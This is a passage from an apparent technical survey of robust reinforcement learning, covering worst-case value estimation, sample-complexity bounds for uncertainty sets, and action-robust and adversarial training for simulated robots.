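The action from the previous section has three possible next states, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values 10, 6 and 0. Its ordinary value is 6.8, and its worst-case value under a chi-square budget of 0.1 is 5.59. If the agent has only one sample, it estimates the observed state's probability as 1. A chi-square set allows no probability on unobserved states, so the set contains only this distribution. The worst-case estimate is therefore 10, 6 or 0, depending on which state was observed, and it averages 6.8, the same as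 the ordinary value, so it gives no protection on average. With two samples the average estimate is 6.18, and with 100 samples it is only about 0.008 above the true worst-case value.

The average error is never negative for any of the distances in the previous section, because the worst-case value under each is a convex function of the nominal probabilities. Its average over random estimates of those probabilities is therefore at least the true worst-case value. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025) puts the bias at order $1/N$ for $N$ samples. Rare transitions make the bias harder to control. For small Kullback–Leibler sets, the bound in *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) grows with the inverse cube of the smallest probability in the model.

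At 100 samples, the bias in the example is tiny compared with the random error of about 0.4, so a method that estimates each value once from a large sample can ignore it. Q-learning cannot ignore the bias because it uses one sample per update and averages out errors over many updates, which removes the random error but not the bias.

One remedy is multilevel Monte Carlo, which estimates the bias and subtracts it. Let $F$ be the worst-case estimate computed from a batch of samples. In the form that *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) gives for robust optimization in general, the method works as follows:

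1. Compute $F$ from a small base batch of $n_0$ samples.
2. Draw a random whole number $J\ge1$ with probability $q(J)$, where large numbers are unlikely.
3. Collect $2^J n_0$ samples. Compute $F$ from the whole batch and from each half, and let $D$ be the first result minus the average of the other two.
4. Return the base estimate plus $D/q(J)$.

On average, $D$ is the change in the estimate when the batch doubles to $2^J n_0$ samples. Dividing by $q(J)$ compensates for how rarely each size comes up, so the average correction is the sum of the changes from all doublings. With $n_0=1$ in the example, the base estimate averages 6.80. The first doubling changes this average by −0.62, and all doublings together change it by −1.21, which gives the correct value of 5.59.

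The method occasionally needs a very large batch of samples. In an early version by Liu and colleagues, the expected number of samples per update was infinite. *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) reduced it to a finite constant. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still considers the approach impractical, because the agent must collect a large batch for the same state-action pair before it can make the next update. This is feasible in a simulator, which can return to the same state as often as necessary, but usually not for a robot in the field.

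### A robust Q-learning update

In one kind of uncertainty set, the contamination model, each transition follows the nominal probabilities with probability $1-\beta$, and otherwise an adversary chooses the next state. The worst-case next value is then $(1-\beta)$ times the nominal expectation plus $\beta$ times the lowest value of any state. This is linear in the nominal probabilities, so a single sample is enough to estimate it without bias.

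Q-learning keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ of estimated returns for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards, and $V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, the robust version that Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use makes the update

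$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma(1-\beta)V(s')+\gamma\beta\min_{s''}V(s'')\right],$$

where the step size $\alpha$ controls how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

In the small example with $p=1$, suppose the current value estimates are 4 for the start, 4.6 for $G$ and 3.6 for $B$. The agent plays $a_1$ at the start, receives no reward and lands in $G$. With $\gamma=0.9$, ordinary Q-learning computes a target of $0.9\times4.6=4.14$ and raises its estimate of 4. With $\beta=0.2$, the robust target is $0.9\,(0.8\times4.6+0.2\times3.6)=3.96$, so the estimate falls slightly. After many updates, the value of the start settles near 3.43 with the robust target and 4.74 with the ordinary one. Part of the difference arises because the robust target allows for moves that the nominal model rules out, such as going from $G$ to $B$.

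This simplicity has a drawback, because the last term in the brackets is the same for every state and action and so never affects which action is best. The robust policy is therefore the one an ordinary agent would choose with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-\beta)$, here 0.72 instead of 0.9. An agent could get the same policy without any worst-case calculation, by giving less weight to distant rewards.

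### Robust policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods skip the table and adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the policy directly, in small steps that increase the return. When a single model is worst for the current policy, the gradient of the worst-case return has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi_\theta,P)=\sum_s d(s)\sum_a Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s,a).$$

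Here $d(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$, with later visits discounted, and both $d$ and $Q$ refer to the worst model. One update has four steps:

1. Find the worst model for the current policy.
2. Compute the action values $Q$ in that model.
3. Compute the visits $d$ in the same model.
4. Move $\theta$ a small distance along the gradient and return to step 1.

Suppose that $p$ in the small example lies between 0.4 and 1, with a nominal value of 0.7, and that the policy plays $a_1$ with probability $x$. The nominal gradient always raises $x$. If $x=0.9$, the worst case is $p=0.4$, where $a_2$ is the better action, so the robust gradient lowers $x$. If $x=0.3$, the worst case is $p=1$, and the robust gradient raises $x$. The updates therefore push $x$ towards 0.5 from both sides, and the step size must shrink or $x$ will keep jumping across 0.5.

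Putting robust action values into the ordinary policy gradient formula does not give the gradient of the worst-case return, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*. The worst model depends on the policy, and the formula ignores that dependence, so its updates have no convergence guarantee. For instance, samples from the nominal model reflect how often the policy visits each state there, which may differ greatly from how often it does so in the worst model.

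Safety constraints add another difficulty. The usual approach adds each constraint to the objective with an adjustable weight, and in ordinary MDPs the best weighted objective has the same value as the original problem. Ma and colleagues construct a two-state, two-action robust MDP where these two values differ. They propose an algorithm that works on the constrained problem without such weights. In a grid world, it met the constraints under model uncertainty, while a non-robust method could violate them in the worst case.

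### Simulators, fixed datasets and live interaction

How much an agent can learn also depends on how it gets its samples. Most theory assumes a simulator that can return a next state for any state-action pair, so the agent never has to work out how to reach a state. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, drawing $N$ samples for each pair takes $NSA$ samples in total.

A learner with a fixed dataset cannot choose which state-action pairs to sample. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) show that their bounds on the data needed with a simulator carry over to this setting if every pair appears in the dataset. The number of pairs, $SA$, is replaced by $1/\mu_{\min}$, where $\mu_{\min}$ is the rarest pair's share of the data. With 100 pairs in equal shares, the two quantities are equal. If the rarest of the 100 pairs makes up one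 record in 10,000, the bound is 100 times larger.

Live interaction adds the problem of exploration. In the small example with $p=1$, an agent that always plays $a_1$ never visits $B$. Under a total-variation set, however, the adversary can send it there, so the agent needs to know how good $B$ is. Even Kullback–Leibler and chi-square sets, which rule out such moves, can make rare ones common. For chi-square sets, *ORVIT* (2025) reaches a data requirement in line with the 2023 simulator result, using interaction alone. For contamination sets, Banerjee and Tsukamoto cite a bound for Q-learning from live trajectories. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps needed for an error of order $\epsilon$ is

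$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}}\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2}+\frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is now the lowest frequency with which the agent visits any state-action pair, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ is roughly the time until its starting point no longer matters.

### Whether robust learning needs more data

Robust learning can need either more or less data than ordinary learning, depending on the shape and size of the uncertainty set. Shi and colleagues showed this for total variation and chi-square sets when the learner can sample from a simulator. The standard measure is sample complexity, the number of samples a learner needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose worst-case return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible from every state. In the table, $H$ is $1/(1-\gamma)$, $\rho$ is the budget and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive nominal probability.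 The entries are for sa-rectangular sets and rewards between 0 and 1, and omit constant and logarithmic factors. The last column gives the number of samples that every method needs on the hardest problems.

| Uncertainty set | Samples that are enough | Samples that every method needs |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ | the same |
| Total variation, $\rho<1$ | $SAH^2\min\{H,1/\rho\}/\epsilon^2$ | the same |
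| Chi-square | $SAH^3\left(1+H\max\{\sqrt\rho,\rho\}\right)/\epsilon^2$ | $SAH^3(1+H\rho)/\epsilon^2$ |
| Kullback–Leibler, $1/H\le\rho\le1$ | $SAH^3\left(\min\{e^{2\rho/p_{\min}},\,1+2\sqrt\rho/p_{\min},\,2/p_{\min}\}+H\sqrt\rho\right)/\epsilon^2$ | $SAH^3\max\{1,\,H\rho e^{\rho},\,\rho^2/(Hp_{\min})\}/\epsilon^2$ |
| Kullback–Leibler, $\rho\ge\ln(1/p_{\min})$ | $SA/p_{\min}$ | the same |

For $\gamma=0.99$, $H$ is 100. Learning with a total-variation budget of 0.1 needs about a tenth of the ordinary amount of data. A chi-square budget of 0.1 requires between 11 and 33 times the ordinary amount, and a chi-square budget of 1 requires about 100 times. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates because the formulas omit constants.

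The total-variation result dates from 2023, and the others are newer. The original chi-square analysis required $H$ times as much data as ordinary learning even for a tiny budget. This made little sense, since a set with zero budget contains only the nominal model. The tighter bounds in Chen and colleagues' monograph match the data requirement of ordinary learning for budgets up to about $1/H^2$.

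Researchers took longer to understand Kullback–Leibler sets, and early bounds contained the factor $e^{H}$, which is about $10^{43}$ for $H=100$. The Kullback–Leibler results in the table come from *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), which gives the first upper bound for these sets to match ordinary learning when the budget is below both $1/H^2$ and $p_{\min}$. The best earlier bound was $SAH^4/(p_{\min}\epsilon^2)$ at every budget.

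The gap between the two Kullback–Leibler formulas remains wide when some transitions are rare. With $H=100$, $\rho=0.1$ and $p_{\min}=0.05$, they give about 45 and 11 times the ordinary requirement. If $p_{\min}$ drops to 0.0001, the first rises to about 6,400 while the second stays at 11. Nobody yet knows where in this range the true requirement lies, which matters in practice because many real systems have very unlikely transitions.

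When the budget $\rho$ is very large, Kullback–Leibler learning again needs few samples. Once $\rho$ reaches $\ln(1/p_{\min})$, which is 3.0 for $p_{\min}=0.05$, the adversary can always force the worst next state that the nominal model allows. The agent then only has to learn which next states are possible, not how likely they are, so the number of samples no longer depends on $\epsilon$. But the resulting policy ignores all probabilities, much as in Heger's early criterion.

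All these results concern discounted returns. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives matching upper and lower bounds for average reward per step, again for total-variation uncertainty sets and with access to a simulator. Model-free methods generally have weaker guarantees than model-based ones. For Kullback–Leibler sets, Wang and colleagues list model-free bounds that grow with $H^5$, or with $H^4$ but depend more strongly on $1/p_{\min}$.

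### Why the shape of the set matters

Total variation makes learning easier because it narrows the differences between states. In every state, the adversary can move up to $\rho$ of the probability to the worst state. Wherever the agent starts, it can therefore expect to land there within about $1/\rho$ steps, and from then on its starting point no longer matters. Shi and colleagues prove that for any policy the worst-case values of two states differ by at most

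$$\frac{1}{\gamma\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$ this is about 10, whereas ordinary values can differ by up to 100. Smaller differences reduce the random error from each sampled next state.

Chi-square sets change shape with the nominal probabilities, which can magnify estimation errors. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 with probability 0.01 and otherwise to a state worth 10. Its expected value is 9.9, which a total-variation budget of 0.1 or a chi-square budget of 1 reduces to about 8.9. If the agent overestimates the small probability as 0.02, the expected value and the total-variation value each fall by 0.1. The chi-square value falls by about 0.5, to 8.4, because the set allows a larger increase in the small probability when its estimate is higher.

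A designer should not choose total variation just because it needs less data, since the sets also differ in which errors they guard against.

### Training over many simulators

Formulas that depend on the number of states are of little use for a robot with continuous joint angles. Practical methods replace tables with neural networks and usually model uncertainty as variation in physical quantities such as mass and friction.

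Domain randomization is the simplest of these methods. The simulator draws physical parameters, such as mass, at random before each training run, and the policy learns to do well across the range of values. Because the parameters stay fixed during a run, the method respects the links between states that a rectangular set ignores. But it optimizes for the average case rather than the worst case, as Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) note in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

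In the small example, let $p$ be 0.9 in nine tenths of the simulators and 0.1 in the rest. Always playing $a_1$ has the best average return, 3.88, but its return is only 0.47 in the simulators where $p$ is 0.1. Choosing actions by coin toss gives a return of 2.37 in every simulator.

Training on the worst fraction of settings is a compromise between domain randomization and the worst-case objective. The learner draws many simulators, measures the policy's return in each, and improves the average return over, say, the worst 20 percent. At a fraction of 100 percent, this is ordinary domain randomization, and it approaches the worst-case objective as the fraction shrinks. In the example, always playing $a_1$ is best when the fraction is above 20 percent, the coin toss is best when it is below, and they tie at exactly 20 percent.

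When the chosen fraction is small, this method discards most of the simulated runs. The policy also learns only about the settings included in training. The theorem by Benyamine and colleagues rules out a Bellman equation for this kind of objective, so the learner has to improve the policy by gradient steps on whole runs.

### Uncertainty sets as a penalty

An alternative is to train in one simulator and lower the value estimates wherever they are sensitive to the model. If the adversary can add any vector of length at most $\alpha$ to the vector of transition probabilities, it lowers the expected next value by at most $\alpha\lVert V\rVert_2$. A penalty, or regularizer, on the value function can therefore replace the search for a worst model.

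This penalty involves the value of every state, so it does not work for continuous states. Zhang, Wang and Boedecker (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization*, apply the idea to the parameters $w$ of the transition function instead. Their penalty grows with the derivative of the transition probabilities with respect to $w$, multiplied by the values of the next states. They build it into soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which one network, the critic, estimates action values and another, the actor, chooses actions. One update works as follows:

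1. Take a recorded state, action and next state from memory.
2. Place a narrow bell-shaped distribution around the recorded next state, as a local model of the transition.
3. Draw several points from it and use the critic to estimate their values.
4. Compute the target for the critic as the reward plus the discounted average of these values, minus the penalty.
5. Move the critic towards this target, then train the actor on the critic's estimates as usual.

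Zhang and colleagues also let the algorithm learn the shape of the set. The algorithm computes how strongly each parameter affects the value of the next state and allows larger changes in the parameters that have stronger effects. The set becomes an ellipse instead of a circle, and it changes during training.

The penalties are larger than necessary. If every state has the same value, no change in the transition probabilities can hurt the agent, but both formulas still subtract a penalty because they do not require the changes in probability to sum to zero.

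In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on six simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to making a four-legged robot run, and then varied physical parameters that had been fixed in training. They compared the original soft actor-critic, versions that penalize only the size of the critic's weights, and three versions of their own method. Each policy's score was its average return over the tested range of parameter values, calculated as the area under the return curve divided by the width of the range, so a policy can score well even if it fails at one end. They also tested their method on a physical Unitree A1 robot, and they report better performance under changed conditions both in simulation and on the robot.

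### Adding robustness after training

Methods that plan while the agent is running can leave the trained policy unchanged. Herremans and colleagues start with an agent that has learned a policy, a value function and a transition model in an unperturbed simulator. Before each action, the agent uses its model to predict the outcomes of several action sequences. It shifts every predicted next state, within a fixed radius, in the direction that most lowers the learned value. One to three shifts were always enough to reach a local minimum. The agent then favours actions that lead to good outcomes even under these shifts.

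Long imagined sequences can reach situations where the model is unreliable. The agent therefore trains several models on different samples of the data and ends a sequence early when their predictions differ too much.

Herremans and colleagues tested robust planning on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, and Reacher, a two-jointed arm. They varied Hopper's torso mass and friction, and Reacher's damping and gear ratio. They trained five agents from different random starts and ran each one 20 times under every changed condition. Robust planning reduced the loss of performance in every case, including when two parameters changed at once.

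Planning without the harmful shifts helped considerably on Reacher, so part of the improvement there came from planning itself. In many other cases, planning helped only when it included the shifts. Without the check on model disagreement, robust planning on Reacher performed worse than the original policy. On Hopper with a changed torso mass, radii of 0.045, 0.06 and 0.075 all worked well, but 0.12 reduced performance. A designer can tune the radius without retraining, but still needs some idea of how much the dynamics will change.

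Monte Carlo tree search also plans at decision time. It simulates many possible futures from the current state, stores them in a tree and spends more simulations on promising branches. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* applies the robust Bellman equation at each node of the tree, with uncertainty sets for rewards and next states centred on the observed frequencies. The value of a state combines its actions through a power mean,

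$$\hat V(s)=\left(\sum_a\frac{n_a}{n}\,\hat Q(s,a)^{k}\right)^{1/k},$$

where $n_a$ of the $n$ visits to the state tried action $a$, and $k\ge1$. If three of four visits tried an action worth 4 and one tried an action worth 2, the result is 3.5 for $k=1$ and 3.61 for $k=2$, and it approaches 4 as $k$ grows. A larger $k$ thus gives less weight to actions that the search tried only in order to explore.

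The error at the root shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as in ordinary tree search, so robustness does not reduce the rate of convergence. When the simulator was wrong, the method outperformed ordinary tree search in two small problems, one in which a gambler bets on coin flips to reach a target sum and one in which an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it.

### Which guarantees survive neural networks

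Chen and colleagues note that the total-variation and chi-square bounds for tabular problems hold for any planning method, not just value iteration, that solves the estimated robust MDP accurately enough. A neural network may do so in practice, but usually nobody can prove that it has. The bounds also depend on the number of states $S$, which is infinite for continuous problems. *Distributionally Robust Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces* (2023) proves sample-complexity guarantees for continuous states and non-linear dynamics, but only for learning with a simulator.

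Zhang and colleagues prove that repeated evaluation of a fixed policy converges to a unique solution if the penalty is small enough relative to the discount factor. The proof assumes exact updates for every state and action, but a neural critic makes approximate updates, and correcting its estimate for one state can disturb its estimates for others.

The post-hoc method of Herremans and colleagues has a link to theory only when it plans one step ahead, where it corresponds to a single application of the robust Bellman operator to the ordinary value function. The link disappears for deeper plans because the agent never learned robust values and so looks for shifts that are harmful according to its ordinary ones. Deeper planning still worked better on Hopper, perhaps because a fall is disastrous under either set of values.

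A gradient search over perturbed states may settle on a perturbation that is bad but not the worst, and the agent then overestimates how well it is protected. The dual formula for Kullback–Leibler sets errs in the other direction, because stopping early gives a value at or below the true worst-case value.

Robust Q-learning can keep its convergence guarantee when a neural network only supplies the initial values. Banerjee and Tsukamoto fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to predict a whole table of action values from a written description of a maze. Robust tabular Q-learning then updates that table, so a poor prediction slows learning but does not change what the updates converge to. In their mazes, starting from the prediction reduced the initial error and sped up learning.

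They also bound the remaining error by conformal prediction, a statistical method that works with any predictor. The basic procedure is to run the predictor on, say, 99 mazes that the network has not seen and rank the errors. The error on a new maze will then be no larger than the 95th smallest of these with probability at least 95 percent. This holds only if the new maze is of the same kind as the other 99, so that any of the 100 was equally likely to be the new one. If the mazes change after deployment, the guarantee no longer applies.

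## Uncertain actions and outside forces

A policy can choose the right action and still fail because the machine does something else. A worn motor may produce less force than commanded, a slow connection may deliver the command late, and a safety system or a human driver may briefly take over. A gust of wind can push a robot off course even when its motors work perfectly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, describe a similar problem in medicine, where a patient may refuse the drug a doctor recommends, forget to take it or take too much.

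Uncertainty about actions is a special case of uncertainty about transitions, since a fault in carrying out an action changes what follows the decision. But few designers could write down a set of transition probabilities for a worn motor, and it is often easier to describe how the executed action may differ from the chosen one. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) proposed two ways to do this, each of which replaces the uncertainty set with a single number $\alpha$.

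### An adversary that sometimes takes over

In the probabilistic action-robust MDP, the agent's action takes effect with probability $1-\alpha$, and an adversary's action replaces it otherwise. If the agent follows policy $\pi$ and the adversary follows $\bar\pi$, the combined policy is

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(s,a)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(s,a).$$

The agent chooses $\pi$ to maximize the return of $\pi_{\text{mix}}$, and the adversary chooses $\bar\pi$ to minimize it, so this is a zero-sum game. The model suits sudden events such as a shove or a brief override.

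Only one of the two actions takes effect at any step, so neither player's best choice depends on what the other does at that step. The Bellman equation therefore splits into two parts:

$$v(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q(s,b),$$

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\right].$$

The agent always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, and it makes no difference which player commits first.

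In the small example with $p=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the agent plays $a_1$ at the start and the adversary plays $a_2$. The agent reaches the good state $G$ with probability 0.9. Since $G$ is worth exactly 1 more than $B$,

$$v(\text{start})=0.9\left[0.9+0.9\,v(\text{start})\right],$$

which gives $0.81/0.19\approx4.26$, compared with a natural return of 4.74.

An adversary doesn't change the best policy here, but it does when one wrong move carries a large penalty. In Cliff Walking, a standard test problem, an agent crosses a grid with a cliff along its bottom edge. Each move carries a penalty of 1. A fall carries a penalty of 100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route passes ten squares next to the cliff. If each move there has a 20 percent chance of turning into a step down, the agent gets past all ten without a fall only 11 percent of the time. A longer route higher up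 the grid is much safer.

This adversary can take only actions available to the agent, so it is more limited than the one in the contamination model, which can send the agent to any state. Its worst action does more damage in some states than in others, so the robust policy can avoid dangerous states, whereas the contamination model only makes the agent discount the future more heavily.

When the transition probabilities are known, Tessler and colleagues solve the game by policy iteration. Each round finds the agent's best policy against the current adversary, then moves the adversary towards the lowest-value action in each state. If the adversary switches completely to that action, each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$, so the error shrinks at least as fast as in value iteration. If it moves only a fraction $\eta$ of the way, the bound is $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$. At $\gamma=0.9$,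 steps of $\eta=0.1$ may therefore need about ten times as many rounds as complete switches. Tessler and colleagues expect smaller steps to work better when the value estimates contain errors.

### An adversary that shifts every action

A motor that has lost some of its strength affects every action a little. The noisy action-robust MDP describes such lasting influences. It applies to continuous actions, such as the force of a motor, and blends the agent's action $a$ with the adversary's action $\bar a$:

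$$a_{\text{executed}}=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a.$$

Suppose actions range from −1 (full power backwards) to 1 (full power forwards). With $\alpha=0.1$, an adversary that plays 0 reduces a command of 1 to 0.9, as if the motor had lost a tenth of its strength. An adversary that plays −1 reduces the same command to 0.8.

Because both actions now take effect together, the agent may gain by randomizing. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a single-state problem whose reward is the square of the executed action. If the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1 and the reward is $0.8^2=0.64$. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between 1 and −1, and the adversary must act before seeing the result, the adversary's best choice is 0 and the reward is $0.9^2=0.81$. Under the takeover model, the agent can simply play 1 every time and receive an average reward of 0.9.

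Blending also makes the game harder to solve, because updating the adversary in policy iteration requires solving a small game in every state instead of picking the action with the lowest value.

### Training both players

For problems with continuous states, Tessler and colleagues adapted DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. Their version trains an actor, an adversary and one critic, all neural networks:

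1. The actor and the adversary each propose an action for the current state.
2. The simulator executes one of the two actions or their blend, with some random noise for exploration, and the algorithm stores the result.
3. The algorithm updates the actor towards actions with higher estimated values, and updates the critic to estimate the return of the combined policy. It does this $N$ times.
4. It updates the adversary once, towards actions with lower estimated values.

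Tessler and colleagues chose the settings on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained five agents for every combination of settings and tested each one for 100 episodes with body masses not used in training. The takeover version worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The blending version was often competitive, but its results showed no clear pattern, and small changes in its settings could have large effects.

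With the settings from Hopper, both versions outperformed ordinary DDPG in most other MuJoCo tasks, even when nothing interfered with the actions. But in InvertedPendulum, where a cart balances a pole, the takeover version did worse than ordinary DDPG, perhaps because the settings did not suit the task or because the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn anything.

In another experiment, performance fell when the adversary was trained more often than the actor. This contradicted the theory that the order of commitment does not matter in the takeover model. The drop may have occurred because the actor received fewer updates, but a stronger adversary may also have pushed training towards a poor solution. The convergence proof does not rule this out because it does not cover neural networks.

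### A worst-case critic instead of a second player

One can also leave out the adversary network. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, let the adversary add a perturbation $\delta$ to the action, with each component at most $\epsilon$ in size. They train a critic that assumes the worst perturbation at every future step. If $\pi(s')$ is the action that a deterministic policy takes in $s'$, this critic learns

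$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}Q_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi(s')+\delta)\right].$$

A gradient search looks for the worst $\delta$, so no second policy has to learn it.

OA-TD3, which adapts DDPG's successor TD3, trains the policy on this critic and an ordinary one, with roughly equal weight. When the gradients from the two critics conflict, the algorithm removes from each the part that works against the other.

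Nie and colleagues compared OA-TD3 with ordinary TD3 and with both methods of Tessler and colleagues, which they ran themselves, using at least ten random starts per method. Each cell in the table gives the natural return, followed by the return under their strongest attack. For the methods of Tessler and colleagues, it shows the higher of the two methods' scores.

| Task | TD3 | Tessler and colleagues | OA-TD3 |
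|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 5,548 → 719 | 705 → 56 | 6,228 → 2,853 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 3,953 → 740 | 2,616 → 1,070 | 4,725 → 1,172 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,155 → 621 | 2,865 → 806 | 3,618 → 914 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 9,745 → 2,941 | 1,461 → 676 | 12,088 → 3,228 |

Random noise lowered ordinary TD3's return on Ant only from 5,548 to 5,447, so testing with noise alone would have made the policy look robust. OA-TD3 had the highest natural return on all four tasks. Under the strongest attack, it had a large lead only on Ant. On the other three tasks, its margin over the next best method in the table was smaller than the standard errors.

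The poor results of the older methods on Ant and HalfCheetah are hard to reconcile with the improvements that Tessler and colleagues reported. Nie and colleagues say that agents often lose natural return when they train alongside an attacker. The two teams also compared against different baseline algorithms, and the older methods are sensitive to their settings. The attacks use a learned critic and a gradient search, so the true worst-case return may be lower than the one in the table.

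### How much data action robustness needs

Protection against takeovers needs about as much data as ordinary learning. Liu and colleagues proved this for tasks with finitely many states and actions and episodes of $H$ steps. For small $\epsilon$, their algorithm finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best guarantee after about

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, apart from logarithmic factors. No method can improve on this order in general, because ordinary learning, the case $\alpha=0$, already requires it.

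Robustness is easy to achieve here because the adversary can use only the agent's own actions, so a learner in an undisturbed simulator can choose the adversary's actions as well as its own. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of every action's value. At each step it takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate with probability $1-\alpha$, and otherwise the one with the lowest pessimistic estimate. The gap between the two estimates at the initial state bounds how far the current policy is from the best one, so the user can tell when to stop training.

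A general algorithm for two-player games would also work, but the best bounds Liu and colleagues cite for such algorithms are larger by a factor of $A$ or $H^2$. Their own model-free version also needs about $H^2$ times as many episodes, or 10,000 times as many for $H=100$.

They trained the main algorithm with $\alpha=0.2$ on Cliff Walking and the inverted pendulum, and then replaced some of its actions with either random actions or a fixed one. The fixed action was a step towards the cliff in the first task and a force of half a newton to the left in the second. Overall, the robust policy received much more reward than one from a similar non-robust algorithm. However, a fixed push to the left is far from the worst possible adversary, so the test is weak evidence of how the policy would perform in the worst case.

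### Delays and lasting faults

Neither of Tessler and colleagues' models describes delayed commands well. When a command arrives late, the machine executes an action that the agent chose earlier, not an arbitrary one. In the small example, a policy that plays $a_1$ at the start and $a_2$ in $G$ and $B$ has a natural return of 4.74. If every command arrives one step late, the $a_2$ chosen in $G$ or $B$ takes effect at the start, so the agent lands in $B$ after every visit to the start except the first. A policy that always plays $a_1$ has the same return with or without the delay.

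If the delay is always $d$ steps, the agent can include its last $d$ commands in the state, which turns the problem into an ordinary but larger MDP. With four actions and a delay of five steps, the number of states grows by a factor of $4^5=1{,}024$.

A guarantee against bounded perturbations added to the action can also cover a delay that varies unpredictably. If a policy never changes its command by more than 0.05 between consecutive steps, a delay of up to two steps shifts the executed action by at most 0.1, so a guarantee for $\epsilon=0.1$ also covers the delay. This guarantee is conservative because it allows for any perturbation of that size, not just old commands.

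The takeover model does not capture lasting faults, such as a motor with reversed wiring, because whether the adversary acts is determined anew at every step. In the small example, permanently swapping the two actions has the same effect as changing $p$ from 1 to 0, so an agent with memory can detect the swap from the first outcome. An agent that plans for a new fault at every step does not use that information.

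The blending model fully covers a motor that stops working only with $\alpha=1$, which would give the adversary control of every motor. The designer can instead let the adversary disable one motor at a time, or train in simulators with different broken motors. Either way, training prepares the policy only for faults that the designer thought of. *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that adversarial training made a vulnerable agent robust to attacks on its actuators, but claims this only for attacks similar to those in training.

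### A second agent that applies forces

Outside forces can act on parts of a robot that have no motor. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a second agent to apply such forces. They borrowed from H∞ control the idea of treating model errors as extra forces on the system. High friction, for example, acts like a force on a robot's feet against the direction of motion. An agent that withstands enough different forces might therefore also cope with masses and friction coefficients it never encountered in training.

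The designer chooses where the adversary may push and how hard. In the tests of Pinto and colleagues, it could push the foot of Hopper, both feet of Walker2d, and the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah. Training alternates between the two players:

1. Give both policies random initial parameters.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run the simulator with both players, and improve the agent's policy for several updates.
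3. Hold the agent fixed, run the simulator again, and improve the adversary's policy in the same way, with the sign of the reward reversed.
4. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

The adversary has to keep learning because an agent that trains against a fixed adversary may learn to beat only that one. The agent and the adversary both used TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update.

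Some of the forces the adversary learned are easy to understand. While Hopper was in the air, the adversary pushed horizontally against its motion. When the foot touched the ground, the adversary pushed upwards, which reduces friction. On the inverted pendulum, it pushed the upright pole in the direction the cart was already moving, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have balanced the pole by slowing down.

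Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with TRPO alone. Without any disturbance, RARL had a higher average return on all four walking and swimming tasks. RARL's best policy scored higher than TRPO's best on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418), but slightly lower on Hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and Swimmer (354 against 358).

To test robustness, Pinto and colleagues trained the policies with standard masses and friction, then varied both. The return of ordinary TRPO policies fell sharply when the friction changed, while RARL policies lost less. RARL policies also did better when torso mass changed, and under most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The researchers then froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it, and RARL again did better. But the new adversary pushed at the same points as the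 one in training, so this test does not show how RARL handles other kinds of force.

### Why alternating training can fail

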